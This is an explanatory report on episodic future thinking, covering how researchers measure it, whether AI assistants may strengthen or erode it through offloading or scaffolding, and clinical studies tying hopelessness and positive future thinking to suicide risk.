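# Conversational AI and the ability to imagine one's own future

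## What imagining one's own future involves and how it is tested

Episodic future thinking is the ability to imagine a specific event that could happen in one's own future, including its place, people, actions and feelings. A man who tells himself that he ought to see more of his sister is thinking about the future, but only in general terms. If he pictures himself on her back step next Saturday, holding the loaf he promised to bring and wondering whether she is still annoyed with him, he is doing episodic future thinking. The psychologists Cristina Atance and Daniela O'Neill coined the term in 2001, and research grew rapidly a few years later.

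People now do some of this thinking with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, asking for help with choosing goals, planning a career or picturing their lives in ten years. A good answer may give them a clearer picture of a possible life than they would have formed alone. Researchers also need to test whether people can still form such a picture without the assistant, and whether they do it better or worse after a year of asking for help. Psychologists had most of the instruments for this long before chatbots existed.

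### Four ways of thinking ahead

Imagining an event is one of four kinds of future thinking that Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter (2016) distinguish in *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking*, using a framework they first published in 2014. A woman considering whether to leave an office job and train as a nurse might do all four. She simulates when she constructs a detailed mental representation of the future, such as her first night shift and the smell of the ward. She predicts when she estimates her chances of getting a training place, or how tired she will feel after a month of nights. She forms an intention, which means setting a goal, when she decides to apply. She plans when she identifies the steps towards a goal and puts them in order: taking a biology course, saving four months' rent, then giving notice.

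Each of the four can concern a particular event in the thinker's own life or a general state of the world, such as the condition of the environment in twenty years. Szpunar and colleagues treat this as a sliding scale, with many thoughts falling between the two ends. For example, someone who imagines having achieved his career ambitions is thinking about himself, but not about a particular day or place.

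The four also depend on one another. People base predictions on simulations, and when the simulation leaves things out, the prediction goes wrong. For example, expectant parents picture the joys of a baby but not the nappies, and an employee looks forward to a promotion but forgets the extra work. In 2016, Szpunar and colleagues listed whether richer simulation leads to better predictions and plans as a question researchers had yet to investigate. Planning also draws on more than imagination. When people in a brain scanner plan how to reach personal goals, such as getting out of debt, the network that is active in imagining events works together with a second network that supports executive control. People with damage to the frontal lobes have trouble with many kinds of planning task. An assistant could therefore affect a person's planning and imagining differently.

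### Building a future out of memories

According to the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis put forward in 2007, a person imagines a new event by retrieving pieces of several old ones from memory and combining them. The man on the back step takes the step from one visit, the bark from another and the loaf from his own kitchen, though he has never experienced them together. The ease with which these pieces recombine would also explain some ordinary errors of memory, since a piece of one event can end up in the memory of another.

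If the theory is right, people who lose their memory of past events should also have trouble imagining future ones. In 1985 Endel Tulving described such a patient, K.C., who said his mind was blank when Tulving asked what he would do tomorrow. K.C. had widespread brain damage after a motorcycle accident, so his case could not show which part of the brain mattered. Another patient, D.B., lost his memory after a cardiac arrest. He could not reliably say what he might do in his own future, but he could discuss problems facing the world, such as global warming.

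The first systematic test came from Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. Five patients had damage on both sides of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that memory for events depends on. They and ten matched controls imagined ten scenes and described them aloud. Seven scenes were commonplace (such as a beach, a museum or a pub) and three were plausible future events, such as meeting a friend. On a 60-point scale of overall richness, the controls averaged 45 and the patients 27.5. The patients' scenes were fragmented, with no setting to connect the parts. But the patients' ratings of how present they had felt in the scenes were similar to the controls', so those ratings alone would not have revealed the deficit. The researchers also gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells that suited each scene, so that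 he would not have to recall them, but his scores did not improve.

Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, report the same deficit in a second group of seven patients. One exception was P01, from the original five, who had dense amnesia but imagined as well as his controls did. A scan found activity in the surviving tissue of his right hippocampus as he imagined. People whose hippocampal damage dates from early life can often describe imagined scenes too, though with effort and perhaps by relying on general knowledge.

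P01's case is a problem for a strict version of the recombination theory, because he could imagine new scenes despite a severe loss of the memories that supposedly supply the pieces. Hassabis and Maguire prefer a rival account, scene construction theory, in which the hippocampus builds a coherent space that the details of a remembered or imagined event then fill. The two accounts differ on what the hippocampus contributes, but in both, imagining is an act of construction that shares many of its mechanisms with remembering.

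Healthy people show the link as well. Addis, Wong and Schacter (2008), in *Age-Related Changes in the Episodic Simulation of Future Events*, had 16 younger and 16 older adults describe past and future events, and counted the details. People who gave more details about past events also gave more about future ones, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Pooling the two age groups may have inflated this figure, because the older adults gave fewer details about both past and future events. Talkativeness does not explain the correlation, because the number of event details in people's descriptions of the future had almost no relation to the number of general remarks they made.

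### Outlook, connection and follow-through

A person may imagine the future well and expect nothing good from it, as when someone pictures next month's dismissal meeting in detail. Another person may feel sure that everything will turn out fine without picturing anything. Hopelessness is the expectation that one's future will be bad or hold nothing good, and clinicians take it seriously because it predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. An assistant that makes its user more hopeful has done something worthwhile, but the user may be no better at imagining the future.

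Future self-continuity is how similar and connected a person feels to their future self. *Testing the modifiability of episodic future thinking and episodic memory* (Goger, Nam and colleagues, 2024) cites research that relates the ability to imagine one's future to a feeling of closer connection with one's future self. The two tend to go together, but there are many exceptions. For example, a woman may be certain that she will be much the same person at seventy but be unable to picture a single day of her life at that age.

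Setting a goal does not guarantee follow-through, as Szpunar and colleagues observe. Part of the difficulty is remembering the intention at the right moment, such as remembering to buy bread on the way home. Stating in advance when and where one will act helps. So does a phone reminder, which is a simple case of cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. A user who carries out every step of a chatbot's plan has followed through, but may still be unable to draw up the next plan alone.

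### The recombination task

The most direct way to test episodic future thinking is to have people imagine events aloud and count what they produce. But a participant asked to imagine a future event involving a chair can, without meaning to, take something that happened last week and move it to next week. To prevent this, Addis, Musicaro and colleagues (2010) used the experimental recombination task in *Episodic simulation of past and future events in older adults*.

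The test takes two sessions. In the first, each participant recalls 35 events from the past five years, none longer than a day, and names one person, one object and one place from each. One to three weeks later, the participant sits in front of a screen, which on the hardest trials shows a person from one memory, an object from another and a place from a third. The participant has three minutes to imagine a plausible event in the next five years that involves all three, and to describe it in as much detail as possible. The experimenter may use general prompts to encourage further description until a bell ends the trial.

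Scoring follows the Autobiographical Interview, a method for studying memories that Brian Levine and colleagues published in 2002. A trained rater finds the central event in the transcript, divides the text into separate pieces of information and classifies each as episodic or non-episodic. Episodic, or internal, details belong to the central event: what happens, where and when, and what the person perceives, thinks and feels. Non-episodic, or external, details are everything else, including general facts, other events, repetitions and asides to the experimenter. Under the rules in *Automated scoring of the autobiographical interview with natural language processing*, a remark about always having enjoyed beach birthdays is external, because making it doesn't require imagining a specific event. Trained raters agree closely, with reliability in the 2010 study of 0.96 for episodic details and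 0.91 for external ones, out of a possible 1.

A second score counts how many of the three items the participant combines in a single scene, so an answer that mentions all three can still fall short of full marks. Addis and colleagues give the example of a friend from Boston, a location in Florida and an umbrella. A participant who imagines walking through Miami in the rain with the umbrella up and meeting the friend gets three points. A participant who imagines walking through Miami with the umbrella and then flying home to dine with the friend gets two, because the friend appears in a different scene.

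Goger and colleagues adapted the task for 15- to 19-year-olds, with 20 memories, half happy and half unhappy. As a control, participants also spent three minutes describing a picture, which requires no imagining of the future. If someone's descriptions of pictures and future events both grow longer, the change may be in how they describe things rather than how they imagine the future. Months of conversation with a chatbot could plausibly have that effect, so a study of AI assistants would need the same control.

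### A description scored by hand

Here is an invented answer to a screen showing a cousin called Nadia, an umbrella and a ferry terminal:

> Next May I'm waiting at the ferry terminal with my cousin Nadia. It smells of diesel. She hands me an umbrella and I feel nervous. I've always hated boats. Last summer we missed this ferry. So, yes, she hands me the umbrella.

A rater would cut it up roughly as follows.

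| Words | Kind of detail | Episodic | Non-episodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next May | Time | 1 | |
| I'm waiting | Event | 1 | |
| at the ferry terminal | Place | 1 | |
| with my cousin Nadia | Event (who is there) | 1 | |
| It smells of diesel | Perception | 1 | |
| She hands me an umbrella | Event | 1 | |
| I feel nervous | Emotion or thought | 1 | |
| I've always hated boats | General fact about the speaker | | 1 |
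| Last summer we missed this ferry | A different event | | 1 |
| she hands me the umbrella | Repetition | | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **3** |

Nadia counts as a separate event detail, following *My Turning Point Tells the Story*, a study of young people's narratives in which an argument with one's mother scores two, one for the argument and one for the mother. The missed ferry is as specific as anything in the answer, but it goes in the right-hand column because it belongs to another occasion.

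A different answer might be, "In five years I'll have a fulfilling job near the sea, more time for my family and a better balance in my life." Its episodic score is zero because it contains no event, even though it reads well. A conversation about career goals can include pages of such sentences.

A high count of episodic details does not show that the imagined event is likely, wise or wanted, and the count depends on the coding rules. Hovhannisyan, Raffaelli and colleagues (2024), in *A novel scoring protocol reveals age-related differences*, devised a scheme that separates concrete, image-like elements of thought from abstract, verbal ones. In their example, "I went to the movies on Saturday", "went to" counts as abstract because it names a non-specific action, whereas the standard rules count an action in the central event as episodic. Raters agree closely under either scheme, which shows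 that they apply the rules consistently but not that the rules pick out the right thing. Scores from studies with different rules are not comparable.

### Counting hopes and rating outlook

The psychologist Andrew MacLeod and colleagues devised the future thinking task, which measures how many future experiences people can name rather than how much detail they give. O'Connor, Smyth and Williams (2014) describe the procedure in *Intrapersonal Positive Future Thinking Predicts Repeat Suicide Attempts in Hospital-Treated Suicide Attempters*. Participants name as many experiences as they can that they are looking forward to, with one minute each for the next week, the next year and the next five to ten years. The total is their score for positive future thinking. Because some people are quicker with words, participants first complete a verbal fluency task, in which they have one minute per letter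 to produce as many words as possible beginning with F, then A, then S. Researchers can then account for verbal fluency when someone names few things to look forward to. Some versions add a round for negative events.

A participant who says "going on holiday" gets one point, and so does one who spends the whole minute describing the holiday. Positive future thinking and episodic detail could therefore move in opposite directions. O'Connor and colleagues also knew of no formal test of whether people score similarly when they repeat the task after days or weeks, which anyone who wants to measure change over months needs to know.

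The Beck Hopelessness Scale measures outlook by self-report. People mark 20 statements as true or false and get a score from 0 to 20, with higher scores meaning more hopelessness. Hopeless people often name few things they look forward to, but a high hopelessness score doesn't always go with a short list. Han and Midorikawa (2024), in *Depression Accompanied by Hopelessness Is Associated with More Negative Future Thinking*, measured both in 66 Japanese students. Twenty of the students scored high on hopelessness without being depressed, and they named more positive future events than the depressed students did, whether or not the depressed students were also hopeless. The study found no difference between these twenty and the students who were neither hopeless nor depressed. The sample was small and included only students, and the cutoff for high hopelessness was only the average for young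 Japanese people, but the result is reason enough to report the two scores separately.

Future self-continuity scales also rely on self-report. In a well-known version, people see pairs of circles representing their present and future selves, ranging from separate to almost fully overlapping, and pick the pair that fits. Some longer questionnaires also ask how vividly people can picture their later selves. Such ratings may be a poor substitute for the slower recombination task, since the amnesic patients rated their sense of being there about as highly as the controls did, even though the patients' scenes were fragmented.

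### What it means to strengthen or erode the ability

Unaided capacity is easily confused with assisted performance. Unaided capacity is how well a person can imagine and plan their future without an assistant, while assisted performance is the quality of what a person and an assistant produce together. If the ferry description had come from a chat with an assistant, its seven episodic details would be evidence of assisted performance and perhaps of nothing else.

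An assistant strengthens a person's ability to imagine their own future if the person is later better at it without help than they would have been under a stated alternative, and erodes it if they are worse.

Whether an assistant is found to strengthen or erode the ability can depend on what using it is compared with, so the comparison has to be stated. In a hypothetical study, three groups of adults all start with an average of 20 episodic details per imagined event. For three months, one group talks its plans over with an assistant, another writes about them in a journal, and the third does nothing special. Tested alone at the end, they average 23, 27 and 20 details, respectively. The assistant strengthened the ability by 3 details compared with doing nothing, but eroded it by 4 compared with keeping a journal, even though the people who used the assistant improved. Reporting only one of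 these results would be misleading.

A decline in a user's ability to imagine the future does not necessarily mean that an assistant eroded it, since older adults produce fewer episodic details than younger ones. If an ageing user's count drops from 20 to 18 over some years but would have dropped to 15 without the assistant, the assistant strengthened the ability. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant over the same years, so researchers have to compare groups, preferably randomly assigned ones. They also have to test imagining and planning directly, because hope, connection to a later self and follow-through could all rise while unaided capacity falls.

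## Why an assistant might build the ability or replace it

People handed over parts of their thinking long before they had chatbots. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out a theory of what triggers this offloading and how it affects thinking afterwards. Their examples include setting phone reminders and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. They give a large role to people's beliefs about their own abilities.

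### When people hand over mental work

Much of the evidence on triggers comes from a computer game that Gilbert designed. Players drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember an exception, such as dragging circle 3 to the top. They can keep the exception in mind, or they can move circle 3 beside the top edge at the start, so that its position reminds them. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a harder version, players forgot about 45% of the exceptions when they relied on memory and about 5% when they set reminders.

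Players who doubted their memory set more reminders, whether or not their memory was poor. When the researchers gave some players easy practice rounds and encouraging feedback, those players became more confident and relied less on reminders, though they remembered no more than before. Even overconfident players set more reminders than were worthwhile, and paying people for good performance reduced the excess, which suggests that people also use reminders to avoid effort. Habit played a part too. Players whom the researchers had forced to use reminders tended to keep using them when they were free to stop.

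If life planning works the same way, some of the people who rely most on an assistant may only think they are bad at imagining their future. In the game, a player could find out within minutes how good her memory was. A poor ten-year plan can take most of the decade to go wrong, so people could misjudge their imagination for a long time.

The later drawbacks are clearest in memory for the material itself. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed the original or the copy, but not both at once. Half the students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original again. They looked less often and held more in mind, so they copied less efficiently but did better on a surprise memory test. In a later experiment, the researchers forced some students to rely on the original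 as much as possible. Those who knew that a test was coming could make up almost all of the loss in memory.

Losing the ability to plan would be worse than forgetting what was in a plan, but there is much less evidence that it happens. Gilbert and colleagues cite an experiment in which using reminders did not make people's unaided memory worse shortly afterwards. They consider fears of long-term decline overstated because those fears are based only on short-term evidence.

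### One conversation in five steps

Suppose the office worker who is considering becoming a nurse asks an assistant what her life might look like in five years. A full answer takes at least five steps, and at each step the assistant can either ask her for the information needed or supply it itself. The replies below are invented.

| Step | The assistant prompts it | The assistant takes it over |
|---|---|---|
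| Recalling relevant memories | Asks when she last looked after someone who was ill, and how she found it | Lists what nurses tend to like and dislike about the job |
| Composing a scene | Asks her to pick one Tuesday five years from now and describe where she is and who is with her | Writes a vivid paragraph about her first night shift |
| Judging the scene | Asks which part of it she finds hardest to believe | Tells her that nursing is a good match for her |
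| Choosing a goal | Asks what she would give up for it | Recommends that she apply for next autumn's course |
| Making a plan | Asks what has to happen first | Produces a month-by-month timetable |

Most real conversations would mix the two columns. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) points out that the same assistant can explain, evaluate, tutor or just provide the solution, depending partly on how the user engages with it. The office worker might spend twenty minutes describing her Tuesday and then let the assistant write the whole timetable.

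An assistant can take over some steps of imagining a future more completely than others. It can write the whole timetable, and it can suggest a goal, but the user still has to adopt that goal. It cannot recall the winter she spent nursing her grandfather unless she has told it, so when it takes over the first step, it uses general knowledge instead of her memories.

The hardest case to classify is when the assistant composes a scene. When she reads the paragraph about the night shift, she pictures it, much as she would a scene in a novel. But she hasn't found the details and fitted them together herself, which is most of the work of imagining if the recombination theory is right.

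### Help that fades

Scaffolding is help that supports a person's own attempt and decreases as they improve. The term comes from a 1976 study by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, in which a tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. Later researchers made explicit that the helper should adjust to what the learner can manage and do less over time, until the learner is in charge of the task.

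With the office worker, the assistant might start by asking where she is on that Tuesday, who else is there and what she can hear. Without these questions, she would have said only that she'd be happier, which doesn't describe an event. A few weeks later, the assistant asks only what she has left out. By the second month, she has already described the day when she opens the app, and she uses the assistant to look for gaps. If this has worked, she now asks herself the questions, and she can ask them about moving to another city as easily as about nursing.

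If an assistant never reduces its help, a user may get very good at answering questions without learning to ask them. Even an assistant that only prompts takes over deciding what is worth asking. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that offloading supports or weakens a capacity depending on whether the person keeps producing, attempting and revising. They also argue that the assistant should let the user frame the problem, which is a stricter demand than asking good questions.

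Some evidence suggests that this kind of design works. In the school mathematics experiment that Richardson and colleagues describe, a tutor restricted to hints largely avoided the later harm that came with an unrestricted chatbot. But this design requires a lot of effort from the user. Richardson and colleagues also cite a small study in which people whose chatbot answered every question did better on an immediate test than people with a Socratic chatbot, because most of the Socratic group disengaged. Someone who wants a career plan late at night may not want to answer personal questions first.

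A general-purpose assistant isn't normally set up to help less over time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) contrasts current assistants with good human collaborators, who know when to hold back. A user can limit the help herself by always making her own attempt first, but this depends on her self-discipline.

### Help that takes the place of practice

On the displacement account, the problem is the attempts the person didn't make, even if the assisted plan is excellent. Richardson and colleagues observe that nobody learns to paint by looking at finished paintings, because a finished painting contains none of the failed studies that taught the painter. The paragraph about the night shift likewise leaves out any failed versions. If the office worker reads twenty such paragraphs instead of making twenty clumsy attempts, she misses the practice of imagining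 her future herself.

How much this matters depends on how much practice a person gets elsewhere. While washing up, sitting in dull meetings or going to meet someone, adults imagine things that might happen to them. A monthly chat about careers would replace very little of that, but taking every small "what if" to an assistant would replace a lot more. Young people may have more to lose. Medical educators use "never-skilling" to describe trainees who rely on AI from the beginning and so never develop a skill. Richardson and colleagues consider it unclear whether the harm extends to skills people already have.

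Displacement could also work through memory. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described the generation effect, in which people remember words better when they produce them from a cue, such as "hot" and the letter "c", than when they read "hot" and "cold" together. By the same logic, the office worker should remember details she thought up herself more easily than ones an assistant supplied, which would give her more to build the next scene from. This is an extrapolation, since remembering a word from a list is very different from remembering an imagined day.

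Users might also come to remember details an assistant supplied as their own. In the experiments in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, people rarely noticed when researchers inserted extra information into their external memory stores, and they often came to remember it as if it had been there all along. A user could similarly mistake an assistant's idea of a good life for something she had always wanted.

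That possibility complicates the last part of the account, which predicts weaker psychological ownership, the feeling that a plan is one's own. The best-known evidence is a study of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or neither. Those who used the language model reported the least ownership, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the study as suggestive at most, because it is small and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. Trials of AI-written goals, discussed later in this report, test ownership more directly. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined six AI journaling apps and users' responses to them, and concluded that too much automation can erode people's ability to interpret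 their own experiences.

Research on earlier tools gives reason to doubt that the loss would be large. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, and another, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second finding is an association, and healthier people may use more technology. Calculators are also an imperfect guide to chatbots, because a student with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can compose the whole answer. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might break the pattern for this reason, but they consider this a hypothesis with little support so far.

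Small effects could still build on each other if someone who doubts her imagination hands over more of the imagining, gets into the habit and has less practice to restore her confidence. "Offloading begets offloading – it can happen," the philosopher Andy Clark told New Scientist. Clark does not think offloading is bad in itself, though, and the main objection to treating every loss as damage comes from his best-known work.

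### When only the tool is missing

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so its contents count among his beliefs. Taking the notebook away would make him less competent, just as removing part of his brain would.

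On this view, testing a person without her assistant after a year of daily use is like testing Otto without his notebook. She will probably do worse, but that may show only that something she relies on is gone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about offloading in general, and cites a 2025 paper by Clark for the related view that unaided performance is not the only legitimate benchmark.

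The reply contains two separate claims. Researchers can test the first, that the person has not changed, by comparing her with people who never had the tool. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for route planning. In the second experiment, some participants practised on maps with visual aids that marked the stops, then planned new routes without the aids. They took about 260 seconds per map, compared with 218 for people who had never had the aids. Their routes were 18% longer than the shortest possible, compared with 14% for the other group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

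So the missing tool did not explain the whole drop, even after a single round of training. The participants had practised a visual method that no longer worked, while the comparison group had been practising the harder method, which relies on memory, all along. People who practised with the aids ended up slower than those who practised without them, but the experiment could not show whether they were also slower than they would have been with no practice at all. It therefore does not establish that the aids harmed anyone.

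The second claim is that the person may have changed but has no need to mind the change. Clark and Chalmers expect brains to develop in ways that complement the tools around them. No experiment can refute the second claim, because it is about which abilities are worth keeping.

Both claims are most convincing for plans. The office worker's timetable meets the conditions Clark and Chalmers draw from Otto's case if it is on her phone, she approved it when she made it, and she now follows it as a matter of course. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can get at it easily, trusts what he reads there and at some point consciously endorsed it. It hardly matters that she can't recite the application deadlines. People can also reasonably let some skills go. *AI as IA* (2025) gives the example of Theodore, who lets an adviser, human or artificial, manage his retirement savings because he has better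 things to do than learn to invest.

The reply is much weaker for imagining. The user has not previously endorsed anything in a scene that a chatbot has just written, and she would be unwise to trust it automatically. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a person using a language model well consults it rather than making it an extension of her mind. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate name for cases in which generative AI helps form an intention, which Otto's notebook never does. Clark and Chalmers also make their argument about beliefs and allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head. A phone can store a description of a ward at four in the morning, but picturing the ward is an experience the user has to have herself.

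She also can't always consult the assistant, even with a phone in her pocket. Her manager may offer her a promotion in person and wait for her reaction, or her husband may ask over dinner whether she has thought about how night shifts would affect the children. She then has to imagine the future without typing anything. Clark himself told New Scientist that he worries about how vulnerable people become if online services become unavailable.

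The second claim fails most clearly when applied to choosing the goal. *AI as IA* holds that someone who could defend weighty moral choices only by repeating a device's reasons would have failed to develop an important part of themselves as a person. Deciding what to want from one's life seems closer to that case than to Theodore's pension. The paper also points out that an adviser can prompt people to reason for themselves, or give advice that they weigh and sometimes reject. People can use an adviser in either way without believing that the mind extends into a phone.

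### Predictions that tell the accounts apart

The table compares people who plan with an assistant for some weeks to people who spend the same time planning in a journal. Both groups then take the same tests alone, once immediately and again after several weeks without an assistant. The extended-mind row covers only the claim that the person has not changed, because the claim that a change needn't matter makes no prediction.

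High assisted performance fits every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. A gap on the first day of working alone could reflect either displacement or temporary difficulty readjusting. If the gap closes quickly, the cause was probably readjustment. Lost practice should take longer to make up, though a researcher who tests people only twice could easily confuse the two.

| Account | Assisted performance | Unaided capacity at once | Unaided capacity weeks later | Transfer to a new area of life |
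|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, with help that fades | Higher, though perhaps not as high as when the assistant does everything | As good as the journal group's or better | Better, if people still ask themselves the questions | Better, because the questions apply to other subjects |
| Displacement | Higher, and perhaps the highest of all | Worse, mainly on the steps the assistant took over | Still worse, until people have made up the practice | No gain, and a loss if they missed practice that other areas also need |
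| Extended mind | Higher for as long as the tool is there | Well below their own assisted level, but level with the journal group apart from a brief cost of switching | Level with the journal group | Level with the journal group when alone, and higher with the tool |

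## Clinical studies of future thinking, hopelessness and suicide risk

Whether an assistant builds or replaces the ability to imagine the future matters most for people who see little to look forward to. Researchers had studied such people for decades before chatbots appeared. In most studies, they measured how patients saw their future and then tracked who later thought about suicide, attempted it or died.

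### Beck's follow-up studies

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck noticed a common theme in 50 depressed, suicidal patients who had been through long-term psychotherapy. They believed that their problems had no solution and saw suicide as the only way out. To find out whether hopelessness came before suicide, Beck and his colleagues measured it in new patients and followed them over time.

Beck, Steer and colleagues (1985), in *Hopelessness and eventual suicide*, followed 207 patients hospitalised for suicidal ideation who had not recently attempted suicide. Over the next five to ten years, 14 died by suicide. Of the measures recorded at admission, only the Beck Hopelessness Scale and a single question about pessimism predicted these deaths. A score of 10 or more out of 20 on the scale identified 91% of the patients who died by suicide. Beck, Brown and Steer (1989), in *Prediction of Eventual Suicide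 in Psychiatric Inpatients by Clinical Ratings of Hopelessness*, had clinicians rate the hopelessness of 141 patients instead of using a questionnaire. Ten of the patients later died by suicide, nine of whom had received high ratings.

The largest of the studies, Beck and colleagues' *Relationship Between Hopelessness and Ultimate Suicide* (1990), covered 1,958 outpatients at a cognitive therapy clinic. The researchers searched death records for the patients' names an average of about three and a half years after the first visit.

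| Hopelessness score at first visit | Patients | Deaths by suicide | Share who died by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1,161 | 16 | 1.4% |
| Below 9 | 797 | 1 | 0.1% |

Sixteen of the 17 patients who died by suicide had scored high on the scale, and high scorers were 11 times as likely to die by suicide as low scorers. But more than half of the clinic's patients scored high, and over 98% of the high scorers did not die by suicide during the study. Beck and colleagues reply that hopelessness, like high blood pressure in heart disease, marks a lasting risk, and that some high scorers may still be in danger after a study ends.

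The figure of 11 depends heavily on there being only one death among the low scorers. If one of the other 16 patients who died had scored 8 instead of 9 or more, the ratio would have been about 5. The researchers also chose the cutoff using the same patients they tested it on, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is, though nearly the same cutoff had worked in the hospital study.

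Hopelessness predicted suicide less well among people who had already attempted it. Beck and Steer, in *Clinical Predictors of Eventual Suicide*, followed 413 such patients and found that, of the ten characteristics they compared, only a diagnosis of alcoholism predicted later suicide. Hopelessness may have failed as a predictor because most people are very hopeless just after an attempt, so their scores differ little.

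### Fewer good events, but not more bad ones

Someone who agrees that the future looks dark may be expecting many bad things or very few good ones, and the Beck scale does not distinguish between the two. In *Components of Hopelessness About the Future in Parasuicide*, MacLeod, Rose and Williams (1993) measured them separately by asking people to name good and bad things they expected. ("Parasuicide" is an older term for self-harm that a person survives.) They tested 24 patients in a Cambridge hospital who had recently taken an overdose, 24 patients on the same wards with minor physical problems, and 24 people from outside the hospital. Participants had 30 seconds for each of five periods, ranging from the next day to the next ten years.

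The overdose patients named an average of 10.0 things they were looking forward to, compared with 15.3 for the other hospital patients and 13.5 for the outsiders. The groups did not differ significantly in how many things they were not looking forward to (averages of 7.5, 8.3 and 8.4). They did equally well at listing words beginning with a given letter, so general slowness after the overdose is unlikely to explain why the overdose patients named fewer good events. Among the overdose patients, those with higher hopelessness scores named fewer good events (a correlation of −0.48), but hopelessness was almost unrelated to the number of bad events they named (0.06).

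The overdose patients named fewer good events than both other groups even for the coming week. MacLeod and colleagues had expected the shortage to appear mainly in the distant future, where people's big plans lie. The patients may have lacked small things to look forward to, such as a friend's visit, as much as large ones, such as a career or marriage.

The most obvious explanation is that these patients actually had less to look forward to. Self-harm is more common among people who are poor or unemployed, and it often follows a run of bad events. MacLeod and colleagues accept this but argue that thinking plays a part too. They cite an unpublished experiment in which researchers gave suicidal patients cues, such as picturing a future situation in which they felt successful. With cues, the patients' shortage of specific examples was no longer statistically significant. The experiment does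 not show that the patients could later come up with such examples on their own.

The two proposed causes can also reinforce each other. In the sequence MacLeod and colleagues propose, someone suffers a loss, finds the future painful to think about and stops thinking about it, which brings some relief. But someone who never thinks about next month also makes no plans to see anyone then, and soon has even less to look forward to.

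Two-thirds of the overdose patients had major depression, and the study had no comparison group of depressed people who were not suicidal, so depression might account for the short lists. Later studies that controlled for depression still linked having few positive thoughts to suicide risk. But among the Japanese students Han and Midorikawa tested, short lists of positive events were associated with depression, whether or not the students also felt hopeless.

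Han and Midorikawa also found an exception to MacLeod's pattern. The 14 students who were both depressed and hopeless named more negative events than each of the other three groups. The researchers write in their discussion that these students also named fewer positive events than the other depressed students, but the comparisons they report include no such difference. They did not measure anxiety, which often accompanies depression and can itself lead people to name more bad events. They also did not measure suicidal ideation, so the study cannot show whether the extra negative events matter for suicide risk. Imagining bad events caused distress, which was one of the reasons the researchers excluded students from the analysis.

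Positive future thinking may predict suicidal ideation better than hopelessness does. O'Connor, Fraser and colleagues (2008), in *A comparison of specific positive future expectancies and global hopelessness*, recruited 237 people in an Edinburgh hospital who had attempted suicide and had also harmed themselves before. About two and a half months later, 144 of them answered questions about suicidal ideation. Patients who had been more hopeless in hospital reported more ideation, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, mood and earlier ideation. When the researchers added positive future thinking to the analysis, hopelessness no longer significantly predicted ideation, but patients who had named fewer good future events still reported more of it.

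Positive future thinking had a modest advantage, explaining an extra 5% of the differences between patients. When the researchers also included people who had harmed themselves for the first time or without meaning to die, the trends were similar but mostly not significant. The comparison may also have put hopelessness at a disadvantage, because it was measured with a questionnaire much like the ones for mood and ideation. Adjusting for mood and ideation therefore removes more of what hopelessness could have explained than of what future thinking could have explained.

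### What doubled odds mean for one person

Beck's ratio of 11 is far above what researchers have usually found. Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Depression and hopelessness as risk factors for suicide ideation, attempts and death*, pooled 166 publications from 1971 to 2014. In each, researchers measured a factor related to depression or hopelessness, and later measured suicidal ideation, attempts or deaths.

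The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one group as in another. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which show how precise each estimate is.

| Later outcome | All depression and hopelessness measures | Hopelessness alone |
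|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 1.96 (1.81–2.13) | 2.19 (1.60–3.00) |
| Suicide attempt | 1.63 (1.55–1.72) | 1.95 (1.59–2.39) |
| Death by suicide | 1.33 (1.18–1.49) | 1.98 (1.46–2.69) |

Hopelessness was the strongest predictor of death by suicide in the analysis, while the severity of depressive symptoms did not significantly predict it. The real effects are probably smaller than those in the table, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. When Ribeiro and colleagues adjusted for signs of this bias, the overall estimates fell.

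A doubled risk can still be very small. In the United States, about 13 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If, for simplicity, we take that as the risk for people who are not hopeless, an odds ratio of 1.98 puts the risk for hopeless people at about 26 in 100,000. The risk roughly doubles along with the odds because the two are nearly equal when a risk is this low. A prediction that 100,000 hopeless people would all die by suicide within the year would be wrong for about 99,974 of them.

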